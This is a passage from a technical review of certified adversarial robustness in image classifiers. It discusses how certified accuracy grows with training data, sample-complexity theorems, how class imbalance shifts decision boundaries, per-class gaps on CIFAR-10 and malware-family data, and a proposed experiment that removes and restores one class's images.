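| Straight line | 5.6 | 2.4 million |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 100% | 7.8 | 11 million |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 95% | 9.4 | 33 million |

The three curves are almost indistinguishable near 62% certified accuracy, but the training-set sizes they predict for 90% differ by a factor of 14. If some classes overlap too much at this radius, no number of images will bring certified accuracy to 90%. Extrapolating over one or two doublings of the training set is reasonable, but over six or more the result depends mainly on the assumed shape of the curve.

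The extrapolations also assume that the network is large enough to benefit from the extra images. When Prach and Lampert added generated images without enlarging their 1-Lipschitz networks, the gains eventually shrank. Even with generated images and 512 million parameters, Hu and colleagues' best network reached 81.7%.

### Why each doubling adds a similar amount

Prach and Lampert suggest two possible reasons why certified accuracy grows with the logarithm of the training-set size. Both start from the idea that a test image benefits mainly from the training images closest to it.

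Suppose only the closest training image matters. If images arrive in random order, the chance that the thousandth is closer to a given test image than all 999 before it is 1 in 1,000. For the fifty-thousandth, it is 1 in 50,000. These chances add up to about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, both from the 1,001st image to the 2,000th and from the 25,001st to the 50,000th. Each doubling of the training set therefore gives the same expected number of improvements per test image, but requires twice as many new images as the previous doubling.

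The other explanation is that a larger training set brings the closest training image nearer to each test image. In a space with d* dimensions, the typical distance between them shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d*), where n is the number of training images. The 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image do not vary independently, so the effective number of dimensions is much lower. Prach and Lampert estimated it at about 28 from the measured distances. At that value, doubling the training set reduces the distance by only 2.4%, and halving the distance takes about 270 million (2^28) times as many images. Over the range of sizes they tested, the distance falls almost linearly with the logarithm of n. If certified accuracy rises steadily as the distance shrinks, it would also grow roughly linearly with the logarithm of n.

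Prach and Lampert found some evidence for that last step. On average, the 1-Lipschitz networks did better on test images that were close to a training image, at least when they measured closeness by the angle between the two images. This fits the first section's point about variety in class coverage.

The same estimate implies that collecting enough images for the nearest-neighbour rule to work is impractical. Prach and Lampert calculate that the training set would need 10³¹ or more images for the closest one to typically be at a distance of about 1.

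### A problem that is easy to learn but hard to learn robustly

Ordinary accuracy also improves with more data, but it needs far less. With the same 50,000 images, certified accuracy reached 62%, while an ordinary network reached a clean accuracy of 94%. Prach and Lampert argue that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on everyday images, because people recognise them accurately even after small perturbations. They prove that a large gap can exist even when a perfect robust classifier is possible.

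The theorem covers a family of classification problems for any number of training examples n. Each input has d = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 values, so for n = 1,000, d = 10 + 7 = 17.

The first 16 values are each +1 or −1, chosen by a fair coin flip. The 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible combinations are the corners of a 16-dimensional cube. A fixed, arbitrary table labels each corner plus or minus, so knowing the labels of some corners doesn't help predict the others. The seventeenth value is tiny and has the same sign as the label, for example +0.01 for plus and −0.01 for minus.

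Ordinary classification is trivial here because the sign of the seventeenth value is always the correct label. A perfect robust classifier also exists. It rounds each of the first 16 values to +1 or −1, which removes any perturbation smaller than 1, and then looks up the label in the table.

The difficulty is learning the table. An attacker can set the seventeenth value to zero with a perturbation of 0.01, so a robust classifier must rely on the other 16. But 1,000 examples cover at most 1,000 of the 65,536 corners, or 1.5%. On the remaining 98.5%, any learning method is right half the time on average over all possible tables. Its robust error is therefore at least 49% on average, compared with 50% for always answering "plus".

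The limit holds for every learning algorithm and every network size, and it caps certified accuracy too.

Robust error falls slowly as the training set grows. After n random examples, the share of corners still unseen is about e^(−n/65,536). A learner that memorises every corner it sees would need about 45,000 examples to reach a robust error of 25%, and about 256,000 to reach 1%. Each additional ±1 value doubles these numbers. With 32 values instead of 16, reaching 1% would take about 17 billion examples, while the last value would still give perfect clean accuracy.

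### An upper limit on the number of examples

Prach and Lampert's other theorem, described in the first section, is that 37 × ⌈1/δ⌉ᵈ examples are enough for the nearest-neighbour rule to reach 99% robust accuracy. The proof divides the input space into N = ⌈1/δ⌉ᵈ boxes with sides of length δ. If a test image shares a box with a training image, the two are within δ of each other in the ℓ∞ norm, so the nearest-neighbour guarantee applies.

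The last step is to calculate how often a test image lands in a box without a training image. If a share p of all images falls in a particular box, the chance that n training images all miss it is at most e^(−np), so the box adds at most p·e^(−np) to the failure rate. This bound is small for very common boxes, which almost certainly contain a training image, and for very rare boxes, which contain few test images. It is largest at p = 1/n, where it equals 1/(e·n). All N boxes together therefore add at most N/(e·n), and with n = 37N this is 1/(37e), or just under 1%.

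In the worst case, the number of training examples has to grow exponentially with the number of input values. For the ℓ∞ norm, exponential growth is always enough if a robust classifier exists. For the ℓ2 norm, Prach and Lampert note that the same argument might need many more examples.

### Which parts of an image a robust network can use

A random table of labels is an extreme case. Real images that look alike usually belong to the same class, so a network can learn about many images from one. Prach and Lampert therefore tested whether CIFAR-10, like the cube, has small features that predict the class well and large features that are hard to generalise from.

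They used principal components, which are directions in the 3,072-dimensional space of images, ordered from most to least variation among the images. They removed some components from every image to make versions of the dataset that each lacked part of the information, then trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network on each version.

| Components kept | Share of variance (%) | Ordinary network: clean accuracy (%) | 1-Lipschitz network: certified, training images (%) | 1-Lipschitz network: certified, test images (%) |
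|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 | 100 | 94 | 93 | 62 |
| 1–512 | 98 | 91 | 89 | 61 |
| 1–16 | 72 | 43 | 64 | 31 |
| 513–3,072 | 2 | 85 | 9 | 9 |
| 2,049–3,072 | 0.02 | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74 | 86 | 65 | 35 |

Components 513 to 3,072, which correspond to the tiny seventeenth value in the theorem, contain only 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network can correctly classify 85% of test images from them alone. The 1-Lipschitz network could certify only 9% of test images from these components. It certified the same percentage of training images, so the problem is that the signal is too small to support a certificate, not that there are too few examples.

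The values in CIFAR-10 images have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the last 1,024 components, with 0.02% of the variance, have a typical length of only about 0.2. Two random images therefore differ by about 0.28 in these components, and a perturbation of 36/255, or 0.141, can move each image halfway to the other in these components.

The first 16 components have the opposite problem. They are large and the 1-Lipschitz network can fit them, but what it learns from them transfers poorly to new images, as with the corners of the cube. From these components, the network could certify 64% of the training images but only 31% of the test images. When Prach and Lampert turned off data augmentation, the training figure rose to 97%.

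The last row combines the two. Without the middle components (17 to 512), the ordinary network still classifies 86% of test images correctly, while the 1-Lipschitz network's certified accuracy on them is 35%. Because the networks differ, the gap isn't due to the data alone. Comparing each network with its own result on complete images is more informative. Removing the middle components lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by 8 points and the 1-Lipschitz network's certified accuracy by 27.

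This is good evidence that a robust network has fewer useful features to learn from than an ordinary one, but weaker evidence that the theorem explains the results on complete images. Prach and Lampert created the cube-like dataset by deleting the middle components that real images have, and a robust network evidently learns a great deal from those components. CIFAR-10 only partly shares the cube's structure, which may be why its certified accuracy rises steadily with more data instead of staying at chance level.

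### An earlier result for overlapping clouds of points

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) had already proved that robustness can require more examples, in a setting that looks less artificial. Each of two classes is a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions. The clouds are centred at θ and −θ, whose entries are about 1 in size. The noise in each input value has a standard deviation σ of the order of d^(1/4), which is about 7 for d = 3,072. A single value is therefore weak evidence of the class, but all 3,072 together identify it.

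One training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The classifier multiplies each value of a new input by the corresponding value of the training example, with its signs reversed if it is from the negative class, and checks whether the sum is positive. The noise largely cancels out over so many values, while the small contributions from θ add up to about d.

An attacker can prevent this cancellation by shifting each value against the sign of its weight. An ℓ∞ perturbation can shift every value by ε, so the attack lowers the sum by ε times the total absolute value of the weights. The weights from a single example are mostly noise of size σ, so the sum falls by about εσd, which exceeds the useful signal of d when ε is larger than about 1/σ. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in the weights by a factor of √n, so the classifier becomes robust when n is on the order of ε²σ², or ε²√d.

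Schmidt and colleagues proved that this is nearly the best possible result. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every learning algorithm has a robust error close to one half. Quadrupling the number of input values only about doubles the number of examples required, which is much slower growth than in the cube theorem. The two results are compatible because they concern different data. Neither can be used to predict how many images a real class needs, but both show that clean accuracy is a poor guide to whether a training set is large enough for robustness.

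The number of training examples needed also depends on the network. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second model, in which every input value is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 needs only one. MNIST images are almost entirely black and white, so the researchers tried similar rounding on them by replacing a network's first layer with a fixed thresholding layer. The network then needed significantly fewer images to become robust. On CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values, the change made no significant difference. Network design can therefore replace some training examples, but only if the data has a suitable structure.

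They also trained networks adversarially on class-balanced subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which has more than 600,000 photographs of house-number digits. Reaching a given accuracy under attack took many more training images than reaching the same accuracy on clean images. On SVHN, which is large enough to show where the curves level off, clean accuracy stopped improving well before accuracy under attack did. They measured only empirical robustness, with a single attack method, but found the same dependence on data as Prach and Lampert, using a different norm and kind of training.

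Some of the additional examples may not need labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split robust error into ordinary misclassification and instability, where a perturbation changes the prediction. Only misclassification depends on the correct label, so training can reduce instability with unlabelled images. They found that this improved empirical robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The approach could help a class with few labelled images but many unlabelled ones, although their experiments do not establish that certified accuracy would also rise.

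### When more data makes a robust model worse

In some settings, robust training gives worse results as the training set grows. In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) studied adversarial training of linear classifiers on two Gaussian clouds, centred at μ and −μ in each input value. They described three cases for the loss on unperturbed test data. When the ℓ∞ radius ε is small compared with μ, the loss always falls as the training set grows. When ε is slightly below μ, the loss falls, then rises, then falls again. When ε is at least μ, every additional example raises the loss once the training set is large enough.

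An example with one input value shows how more data can do harm. Let μ = 1, ε = 1.5, and the standard deviation of the noise be 2. The classifier has one weight w between −1 and 1, and w = 1 is best for clean data. Let u be the average of the training values, with the sign reversed for negative-class examples. Training chooses w to maximise w·u − ε·|w|, where the second term is the damage an attacker can do. If u is above 1.5, the best choice is w = 1. If u is between −1.5 and 1.5, every nonzero weight makes the expression negative, so the best choice is w = 0.

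With one training example, noise often pushes u above 1.5, and the average weight is about 0.30. With 16 examples, u is usually closer to its true value of 1, and the average weight falls to 0.16. With 100 examples, the average weight is 0.006. The classifier does worse on clean data as the sample grows because a larger sample shows that the attacker is too strong for any nonzero weight to help.

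Min and colleagues' proof uses a different formula, which gives w its full magnitude and the opposite sign to u, instead of zero, when u is smaller than ε. That formula does not solve the training problem as they state it. For example, if u = 1 and ε = 1.5, w = −1 gives −2.5, which is worse than the 0 that w = 0 gives. With the correct weights, the loss still eventually rises when ε is above μ. But when ε is below μ, the loss falls with every additional example, so the case in which it falls, rises and falls again does not occur in this model.

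*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) introduced the formula and used it to show that the gap in clean loss between robust and ordinary models can widen as data is added. The gap can still widen with the correct weights, but this does not mean that the robust model got worse, since both models may be improving at different rates.

Min and colleagues also found evidence that does not depend on the formula. They counted classification errors in simulations with μ = 1 and a standard deviation of 1. As the training set grew, error fell for ε up to 0.5, rose and then fell for ε between 0.7 and 1, and rose for larger ε. More data already hurt a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier, at ε = 0.7. They also proved a similar result for a simple two-dimensional problem in which the classes are 2μ apart. The clean error in this problem is always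 zero if ε is less than 2μ, and always increases with more data if ε is greater than 2μ and at most 1/2.

All these results require a radius large compared with the distance between the classes. In the Gaussian model with ε above μ, an attacker can move the centres of both clouds to the same point, so no classifier can be robust at both centres. Few correct predictions could then be certified, however large the training set was.

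The results also concern clean performance, not certified accuracy, although a large enough fall in clean accuracy would reduce certified accuracy too. But on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, Prach and Lampert found that certified accuracy rose throughout the range of training-set sizes they tested, so there is no sign that this radius is large enough for more data to do harm.

The risk is greater at larger radii and for classes that closely resemble each other. If certified accuracy for a class falls when its training set grows, and repeated runs confirm this, it makes sense to retrain with a smaller ε before removing any images. If accuracy then no longer falls, the radius was probably too large for the distance between that class and its neighbours.

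## Removing and restoring the training examples of one class

The most direct way to test whether a class lacks data is to delete some of its training images, retrain the network and verify it, then restore the images and repeat the measurement. No published study appears to have done this for certified robustness to input changes, or to have compared restoring images with using data augmentation or a larger network.

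The closest experiment is in *Abstract Gradient Training*, where Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues used retinal scans from one normal and three abnormal classes. They first trained a network to separate normal from abnormal scans, leaving out the rarest abnormal class, drusen (small deposits under the retina). They then added the drusen scans and retrained only the last layer, with drusen making up half of each batch. They mainly tested how many of the added scans an attacker could corrupt without doing much damage. Even with no corrupted scans, certified accuracy fell below 50% for input perturbations of 0.009. But they give no matching figure for the network before the drusen scans were added, so the experiment does not measure how restoring a class affects its certificates.

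The same method can prove that a prediction would survive the removal of any n training examples, but it can't replace the experiment. The proof covers only the unperturbed input, so an image could keep its label and still lose its certificate. The experiment also removes far more examples. Deleting 90% of the cats in CIFAR-10 removes 4,500, whereas Sosnin and colleagues computed bounds for changes to between 1 and 15 examples on a toy dataset of 3,000 points.

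### How a class can lose certificates but keep its accuracy

Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network trained on all the cat images gives a test photograph of a cat a margin of 0.30, and a network retrained without most of those images gives it a margin of 0.15. The certified radius is the margin divided by √2, so it falls from 0.212 to 0.106. Both networks label the photograph "cat", so clean accuracy does not change, but only the first network can certify the photograph at the usual test radius of 0.141.

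The effect on a whole class depends on the initial margins of its images. An image needs a margin of about 0.20 to pass at this radius. If the margins of the test cats are spread evenly between 0 and 0.60, two thirds of the cats pass. If every margin halves, only one third pass, although the network still labels every cat correctly. If all the margins had started between 0.50 and 0.60, every cat would still pass after they halved. The same loss of data can therefore greatly reduce the number of images that pass in one class and leave it unchanged in another, so it is useful to record the margins as well as that number.

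These figures only illustrate the arithmetic. The missing experiment would measure how far margins actually fall when a class loses a given number of images.

### How imbalance moves the decision boundary

Deleting cat images gives the network fewer cats to learn from and makes cats a smaller share of the training set. The smaller share can reduce certified robustness on cats even if the remaining images contain everything there is to learn about them. Training minimises the total loss over all images. When cats are rare, mistakes on them add little to that total, so moving the decision boundary towards the cats can reduce the total loss.

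*Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) contains a theorem about two classes with Gaussian noise, where the larger class has r times as many examples as the smaller one. The error on the smaller class rises steadily with r, with or without perturbations, for both the best ordinary classifier and the best robust one. Although robust training is meant to increase robustness, the smaller class is less robust under the robust classifier than under the ordinary one.

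A version with a single input value shows why. Let the common class be centred at +2 and the rare class at −2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and let the perturbation radius be 1. The best ordinary classifier puts its boundary where the two classes are equally likely, at −ln r / 4. An attacker can move every input by 1 towards the boundary, which in effect centres the classes at +1 and −1, so the best robust classifier puts its boundary at −ln r / 2. The table gives the results for equal classes and for r = 10.

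| Classes and classifier | Boundary | Rare class, clean accuracy (%) | Rare class, certified (%) | Common class, certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, either classifier | 0 | 97.7 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 10 to 1, ordinary | −0.58 | 92.3 | 66.4 | 94.2 |
| 10 to 1, robust | −1.15 | 80.2 | 44.0 | 98.4 |

Both classifiers in this example are built from the exact distributions, so none of the losses come from a lack of examples. The robust classifier certifies more inputs overall, 93.5% against 91.7%, but it certifies more of the common class and fewer of the rare one. Counting each rare example ten times would move the boundary back to 0.

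*Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (2022) splits the loss of accuracy from robustness, for linear classifiers on Gaussian data, into two parts. One part comes from a change in the direction of the weight vector and lowers accuracy even when the classes are equally common. The other comes from a change in the vector's length and widens the accuracy gap between the classes when one is more common. The example above has only the second part. The weight on the input is 4 for the ordinary classifier and 2 for the robust one, while the common class's advantage stays at ln r, so this advantage moves the robust classifier's boundary twice as far as the ordinary one's. Class imbalance has a fundamentally different effect when the noise is heavy-tailed, so the table can't be used to estimate the size of the shift in real images.

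Neural networks can show the same shift. In *Provable Instance Specific Robustness via Linear Constraints*, Humayun, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) trained a network to separate two interlocking crescents of points in the plane, with one crescent undersampled 20 to 1. They computed the decision boundary exactly and found that it passed closer to the smaller class. They did not show the same network trained on equal classes, so their result is evidence for the direction of the shift but not its size.

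### Unequal classes under attack

Recent work on class imbalance and robustness mostly concerns adversarial training and measures empirical robustness, not certified accuracy. *TAET* (2025) notes that few studies have tried to improve robustness on long-tailed data, and that networks trained on such data tend to be overconfident in the common classes.

Rare classes seem to fall further behind overall accuracy under attack than on clean images. *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (2026) reports results for one network on CIFAR-10-LT, a version of CIFAR-10 with classes of unequal size. Clean accuracy was 64.6% over all classes and 58.8% over the rare ones. Under attack, the figures were 33.0% and 22.3%. Rare-class accuracy was therefore about nine tenths of overall accuracy on clean images but only two thirds under attack. The errors tended to be images of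 rare classes mistaken for particular common classes that resemble them.

Changing the training objective, without adding images, raised accuracy on rare classes under attack from 22.3% to 25.0%, so part of the weakness on these classes came from the objective rather than a lack of examples. *Taming the Long Tail* (2026) also aims to improve robustness on rare classes, but it does so by generating adversarial perturbations that rebalance training between classes.

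*Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) comes closer to reducing a class's training examples by several different amounts. It compares training methods on increasingly imbalanced versions of CIFAR-100. For every method, accuracy under a standard suite of attacks fell as the imbalance grew. But the usual way of building these datasets also shrinks them. At a 100-to-1 ratio between the largest and smallest classes, the largest keeps its 500 images, the smallest keeps 5, and the total falls from 50,000 to about 10,800. A drop in overall robustness could come from the imbalance or from the loss of almost four fifths of the data.

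There is also evidence that class imbalance sometimes matters little. *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Training Data Perturbations* trained two convolutional networks on eight increasingly unbalanced versions of MNIST. Accuracy on the ordinary test set hardly changed, and the effect on robustness was minor, although resistance to random noise sometimes fell. A plausible reason is that certified accuracy on MNIST levels off long before the full training set is used, so removing many images of one digit probably has little effect.

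### Certified malware families

Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, provide certificates for classes of very different sizes. They verified networks that sort malicious programs into 25 families. The dataset, Malimg, represents each program as a greyscale picture with one pixel per byte. They trained three networks on 8,404 of these pictures, scaled to 64 by 64 pixels. One network had no hidden layer, and the other two had a convolutional layer of size 4 and 16 respectively. All three were 98% or 99% accurate on the remaining 935 pictures.

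They then randomly chose five test pictures from each family and ran the verifier NNV on the same 125 pictures for every network. The table shows how many of each family's five pictures NNV proved robust at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255.

| Family | Training images | No hidden layer | Size 4 | Size 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skintrim.N | 55 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Wintrim.BX | 72 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Autorun.K | 81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
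| Agent.FYI | 91 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Adialer.C | 97 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Lolyda.AA3 | 98 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Swizzor.gen!E | 103 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Swizzor.gen!I | 107 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Malex.gen!J | 111 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Obfuscator.AD | 117 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C2LOP.P | 121 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Rbot!gen | 133 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Lolyda.AT | 134 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Dontovo.A | 137 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Dialplatform.B | 152 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Lolyda.AA1 | 153 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
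| Lolyda.AA2 | 159 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Alueron.gen!J | 173 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C2LOP.gen!g | 175 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Fakerean | 306 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Instantaccess | 356 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| VB.AT | 383 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Yuner.A | 775 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Allaple.L | 1,491 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Allaple.A | 2,824 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Across the three networks, NNV certified 68% of the pictures from the 14 families with fewer than 140 training images, and 96% of those from the other 11. The five families with fewer than half of their pictures certified all had between 81 and 121 training images. But the rank correlation between a family's number of training images and its total number of proofs is only about 0.34. With 25 families, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in ten.

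Some small families were exceptions. Skintrim.N had the fewest training images of all, yet NNV certified all five of its pictures on every network. NNV also certified every tested picture of Agent.FYI, Adialer.C and Obfuscator.AD, which are about the same size as the weakest families. Five pictures are too few for a precise figure, and the results from the three networks are not independent because they use the same pictures. Even so, chance would rarely produce a difference as large as five out of five for Skintrim.N and none out of five for Autorun.K.

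A proof can be missing for several reasons, which the family counts do not separate. NNV first checks 500 randomly perturbed copies of a picture for a counterexample, then computes two approximate bounds, and returns "unknown" if neither gives a proof. A second verifier, nnenum, certified 80% to 86% of the pictures at this radius, compared with 76% to 83% for NNV, so some of the pictures NNV failed to certify were robust.

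Misclassification explains only part of the pattern. On the size-16 network, three families had no proofs. The network labelled an average of 96% of pictures correctly across the 25 families, so its errors add up to about one family's worth of pictures. These errors could account for only one of the three families without proofs.

### What differs between the families besides their size

The families also differ in how much their members vary. Gibert, Totosis and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Packing on Machine Learning-Based Malware Detection and Classification*, examined the programs behind the Malimg pictures and could identify 14 of the 25 families perfectly from simple structural features such as section names. All VB.AT programs have one section in common, identical byte for byte. Programs that share large parts of their bytes produce similar pictures, so a few dozen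 examples can cover most of the variation in such a family. That may be why 55 examples were enough for Skintrim.N.

Some of the similarity comes from packers and has little to do with what the malware does. Packers are tools that malware authors often use to compress or disguise a program, and they leave recognisable traces. Of the 159 Lolyda.AT samples, 158 use the same packer, UPX, and no other family in the dataset uses it. Gibert and colleagues therefore ask whether such classifiers recognise malware or packers. If they recognise packers, more Lolyda.AT programs packed with UPX would increase the number of training examples but add little variety.

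Similarity between families is another possible cause. Swizzor.gen!E and Swizzor.gen!I share the name Swizzor, and *Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis* (2026) describes a malware naming scheme that groups programs with similar code. If the two families' pictures are also alike, the boundary between them has to pass close to both, however many examples each has. This can't be the whole explanation, because Lolyda.AA1, AA2 and AA3 also share a name and NNV certified nearly all of their pictures.

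The table therefore disproves the rule that a class with few training images cannot be certified. It can also help researchers choose which classes to investigate. But it doesn't show whether another 500 examples of Autorun.K would produce any certificates, because nobody varied the number of examples within one family. Comparing classes with equal counts would not answer this either, since classes can differ in robustness even when they have the same number of training images, as *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) reports for adversarial training.

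### An experiment that separates the causes

A sound experiment would change one class and keep everything else as constant as possible. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so the baseline could use 4,500 from each class and keep 500 in reserve. Cutting the cat class to 450 images then removes 4,050, which can be replaced with 450 reserve images from each of the other nine classes. The training set stays at 45,000 images, so every network can train for the same number of steps and the same number of passes over the data.

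Filling the places of the removed cat images keeps the training set the same size but leaves cats with a much smaller share of the loss. Two more versions separate the effect of that smaller share from the effect of the missing images. The shares in the table are calculated assuming that the average loss per image, before weighting, is the same in every class.

| Version | Cat images | Other images | Weight of each cat image | Cats' share of the loss |
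|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4,500 | 40,500 | 1 | 10% |
| Cut | 450 | 44,550 | 1 | 1% |
| Cut and reweighted | 450 | 44,550 | 11 | 10% |
| Uncut but down-weighted | 4,500 | 40,500 | 1/11 | 1% |

Suppose certified accuracy for cats is 50% in the baseline, 30% after the cut, and 38% after the cut with reweighting. Reweighting recovers 8 of the 20 lost points without adding any cat images, so those 8 were due to cats' smaller share of the training set. The other 12 are probably due to the missing images, although the extra images of other classes may contribute a little. The down-weighted version checks this split by keeping every cat image and reducing only their influence. It should lose about 8 points if the two effects add up. If the loss is very different, the effects interact and no single split is correct.

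Intermediate cuts, to 2,250 and 1,125 cat images, would show how certified accuracy changes as the class shrinks. If it hardly drops until the last cut, the class has more images than it needs, and collecting more is unlikely to help. If it drops at every step, the class probably needs more data even at its full size.

Another version could delete the cat images without replacing them, which is closer to what happens when a class is hard to collect. The training set would then shrink to 40,950 images, and training would need about 10% more passes to keep the computation equal, as in Prach and Lampert's experiments.

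### Removing a kind of cat instead of random cats

Deleting images at random leaves much of a class's variety intact, so an experiment should also remove the same number of images as whole subgroups, such as all the cats seen from behind. If the dataset has no subgroup labels, a clustering algorithm can form the subgroups.

Kilinc and Uysal (2017), in *Clustering-based Source-aware Assessment of True Robustness for Learning Models*, did this with MNIST, although they measured ordinary accuracy, not certificates. They divided the images of each digit into five clusters. In one kind of split, they tested on one whole cluster of each digit and trained on the other four. In the other, they tested on a random fifth of every cluster, so the training set included all the clusters. They repeated each kind of split 100 times with different random choices. The table gives the mean accuracy of their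 smallest convolutional network.

| Training images | Test clusters present in training (%) | Test clusters absent from training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 93.97 | 82.78 |
| 3,000 | 97.04 | 87.99 |
| 10,000 | 98.49 | 91.72 |
| About 56,000 | 99.30 | 94.87 |

The network did better when trained on 3,000 images drawn from all clusters than on about 56,000 images that excluded the test clusters, so variety mattered more than an almost twentyfold increase in training-set size. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar clusters also depended on the digit. The digit 1 looked easy in the ordinary split, but with larger training sets the network did worse on unfamiliar 1s than on unfamiliar 5s, relative to its accuracy on familiar examples. A larger network also narrowed the gap. With the full training set, the largest of the three convolutional networks reached 98.05% accuracy on absent clusters.

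A certification experiment should measure certified accuracy separately on test cats from the deleted subgroup. If accuracy falls sharply on these cats but hardly changes on the others, the class lacks a particular kind of image, and adding randomly chosen new cat images would be an inefficient remedy. The random and subgroup versions should delete the same number of cat images, or the comparison will again mix the effect of the number of images with the effect of their variety.

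### Putting the images back

Training from scratch on the restored set repeats the baseline. With the same seeds it should give nearly the same network, so new seeds are needed to make the step useful. If certified accuracy then returns to the baseline level, the missing images are a credible cause of the drop. If it does not, either something else changed between the runs, such as the software or the verifier's time limit, or the original difference was due to chance.

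Restoring the images in parts provides more information. For instance, putting back only the images of cats seen from behind tests whether their absence caused most of the loss. One can also restore the images and continue training the network that was trained without them, as Sosnin and colleagues did with drusen. This takes less computation than training from scratch, but it tests something different, because a network first trained without the images may not reach the baseline even after they are all restored.

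Alternatives to restoring the real data can be tested from the same reduced training set. One version replaces the 4,050 removed cats with altered copies of the remaining ones, another replaces them with generated cats, and a third trains a larger network on the reduced set. Each result can then be compared with the original network trained on the reduced set, as a lower baseline, and with the network trained after the real cats are restored, as a reference point.

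Every version needs to be trained with several seeds. Even at the lower end of the spread that Le and Cao measured, detecting a 10-point difference takes about six networks per version, so the four versions in the weighting table would need 24. A 1-Lipschitz design takes less computation because it needs no verifier, but the result might not apply to other kinds of network.

### Watching the other classes

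The experiment should also report results for the other nine classes. In the Gaussian example, making one class rare raised certified accuracy in the common class from 84% to 98% under robust training. Removing the cat images could likewise raise certified accuracy on dogs, and restoring them could reverse that gain. If restoring them raises certified accuracy by ten points on cats but lowers it by eight on dogs, the decision boundary may have moved towards the dogs without much overall improvement.

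An experiment by Humayun and colleagues shows how large such a side effect can be. They trained a network on MNIST and found that it was weakest on nines, classifying only 28.3% of the test nines correctly under a strong suite of attacks at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. They then continued training, without new images, under constraints that forced the network to give the same answer at 50 points placed around each training nine. This raised accuracy on nines under attack to 86.8%. The result is empirical because 50 points cannot enclose an image with 784 pixels, although they describe the method as provable.

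The constraints also raised accuracy on unperturbed nines, from 97.5% to 99.8%. But accuracy over all ten digits fell from 97.9% to 90.2%, so accuracy on digits 0 to 8 dropped to about 89%. Adversarial training on the nines alone gave 83.0% accuracy on nines under the same attacks, which was lower than with the constraints, but it kept overall accuracy at 96.8%.

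## Why some classes are hard to certify even with equal data

Robust networks can perform poorly on a class even when they train on all of its images. CIFAR-10's classes are all the same size, yet robust networks trained on it do far better on cars than on cats.

### Class gaps on a balanced dataset

*To Be Robust or to Be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reported this gap for classifiers certified with randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10. For ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.5, certified error was high on cats and dogs and low on cars and ships. The paper's chart gives no exact values, but *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) gives the accuracy of similar classifiers on unperturbed images. With noise of σ = 0.12, the smoothed classifier recognised 67% of cats and 92% of cars. With σ = 1.00, it recognised 22% of cats and 68% of ships.

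The gap in certified accuracy is just as wide. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, tested a network that Cohen and colleagues had trained with σ = 0.25. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, its certified accuracy was 60.0% overall but 32% in the weakest class.

Xu and colleagues give exact figures for every class after adversarial training. These are empirical, with an attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

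| Class | Ordinary training, clean (%) | Adversarial training, clean (%) | Adversarial training, under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7 | 65.2 | 17.3 |
| Deer | 93.9 | 79.2 | 25.3 |
| Bird | 93.6 | 76.7 | 31.6 |
| Dog | 90.0 | 73.1 | 33.6 |
| Frog | 94.9 | 87.4 | 48.5 |
| Horse | 94.8 | 90.2 | 53.0 |
| Plane | 96.0 | 88.3 | 55.1 |
| Truck | 95.7 | 90.5 | 57.7 |
| Ship | 96.5 | 93.6 | 59.2 |
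| Car | 98.2 | 93.9 | 65.7 |

The six animals are the six weakest classes under attack. The gap between cats and cars is already 9.5 points after ordinary training, and it grows to 48.4 points under attack. Cats or dogs also rank last on every network in Shah and colleagues' GF-Scores.

The differences between classes seem to come more from the images than from the network. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* compared the class accuracies of several network designs on CIFAR-10 and found nearly the same pattern in all of them. Changing the optimiser or learning-rate schedule also had little effect.

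### How similar classes limit each other

Suppose a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog are 0.20 apart in the ℓ2 norm. At a radius of 0.141, their ε-balls overlap, and a classifier can give each image in the overlap only one label, so at most one of the two photographs can be certified with its correct label at that radius. In general, the certified radii of two images with different predictions cannot add up to more than the distance between the images. If the balls do not quite touch, both images can be certified, but the decision boundary has to fit into the narrow gap between them.

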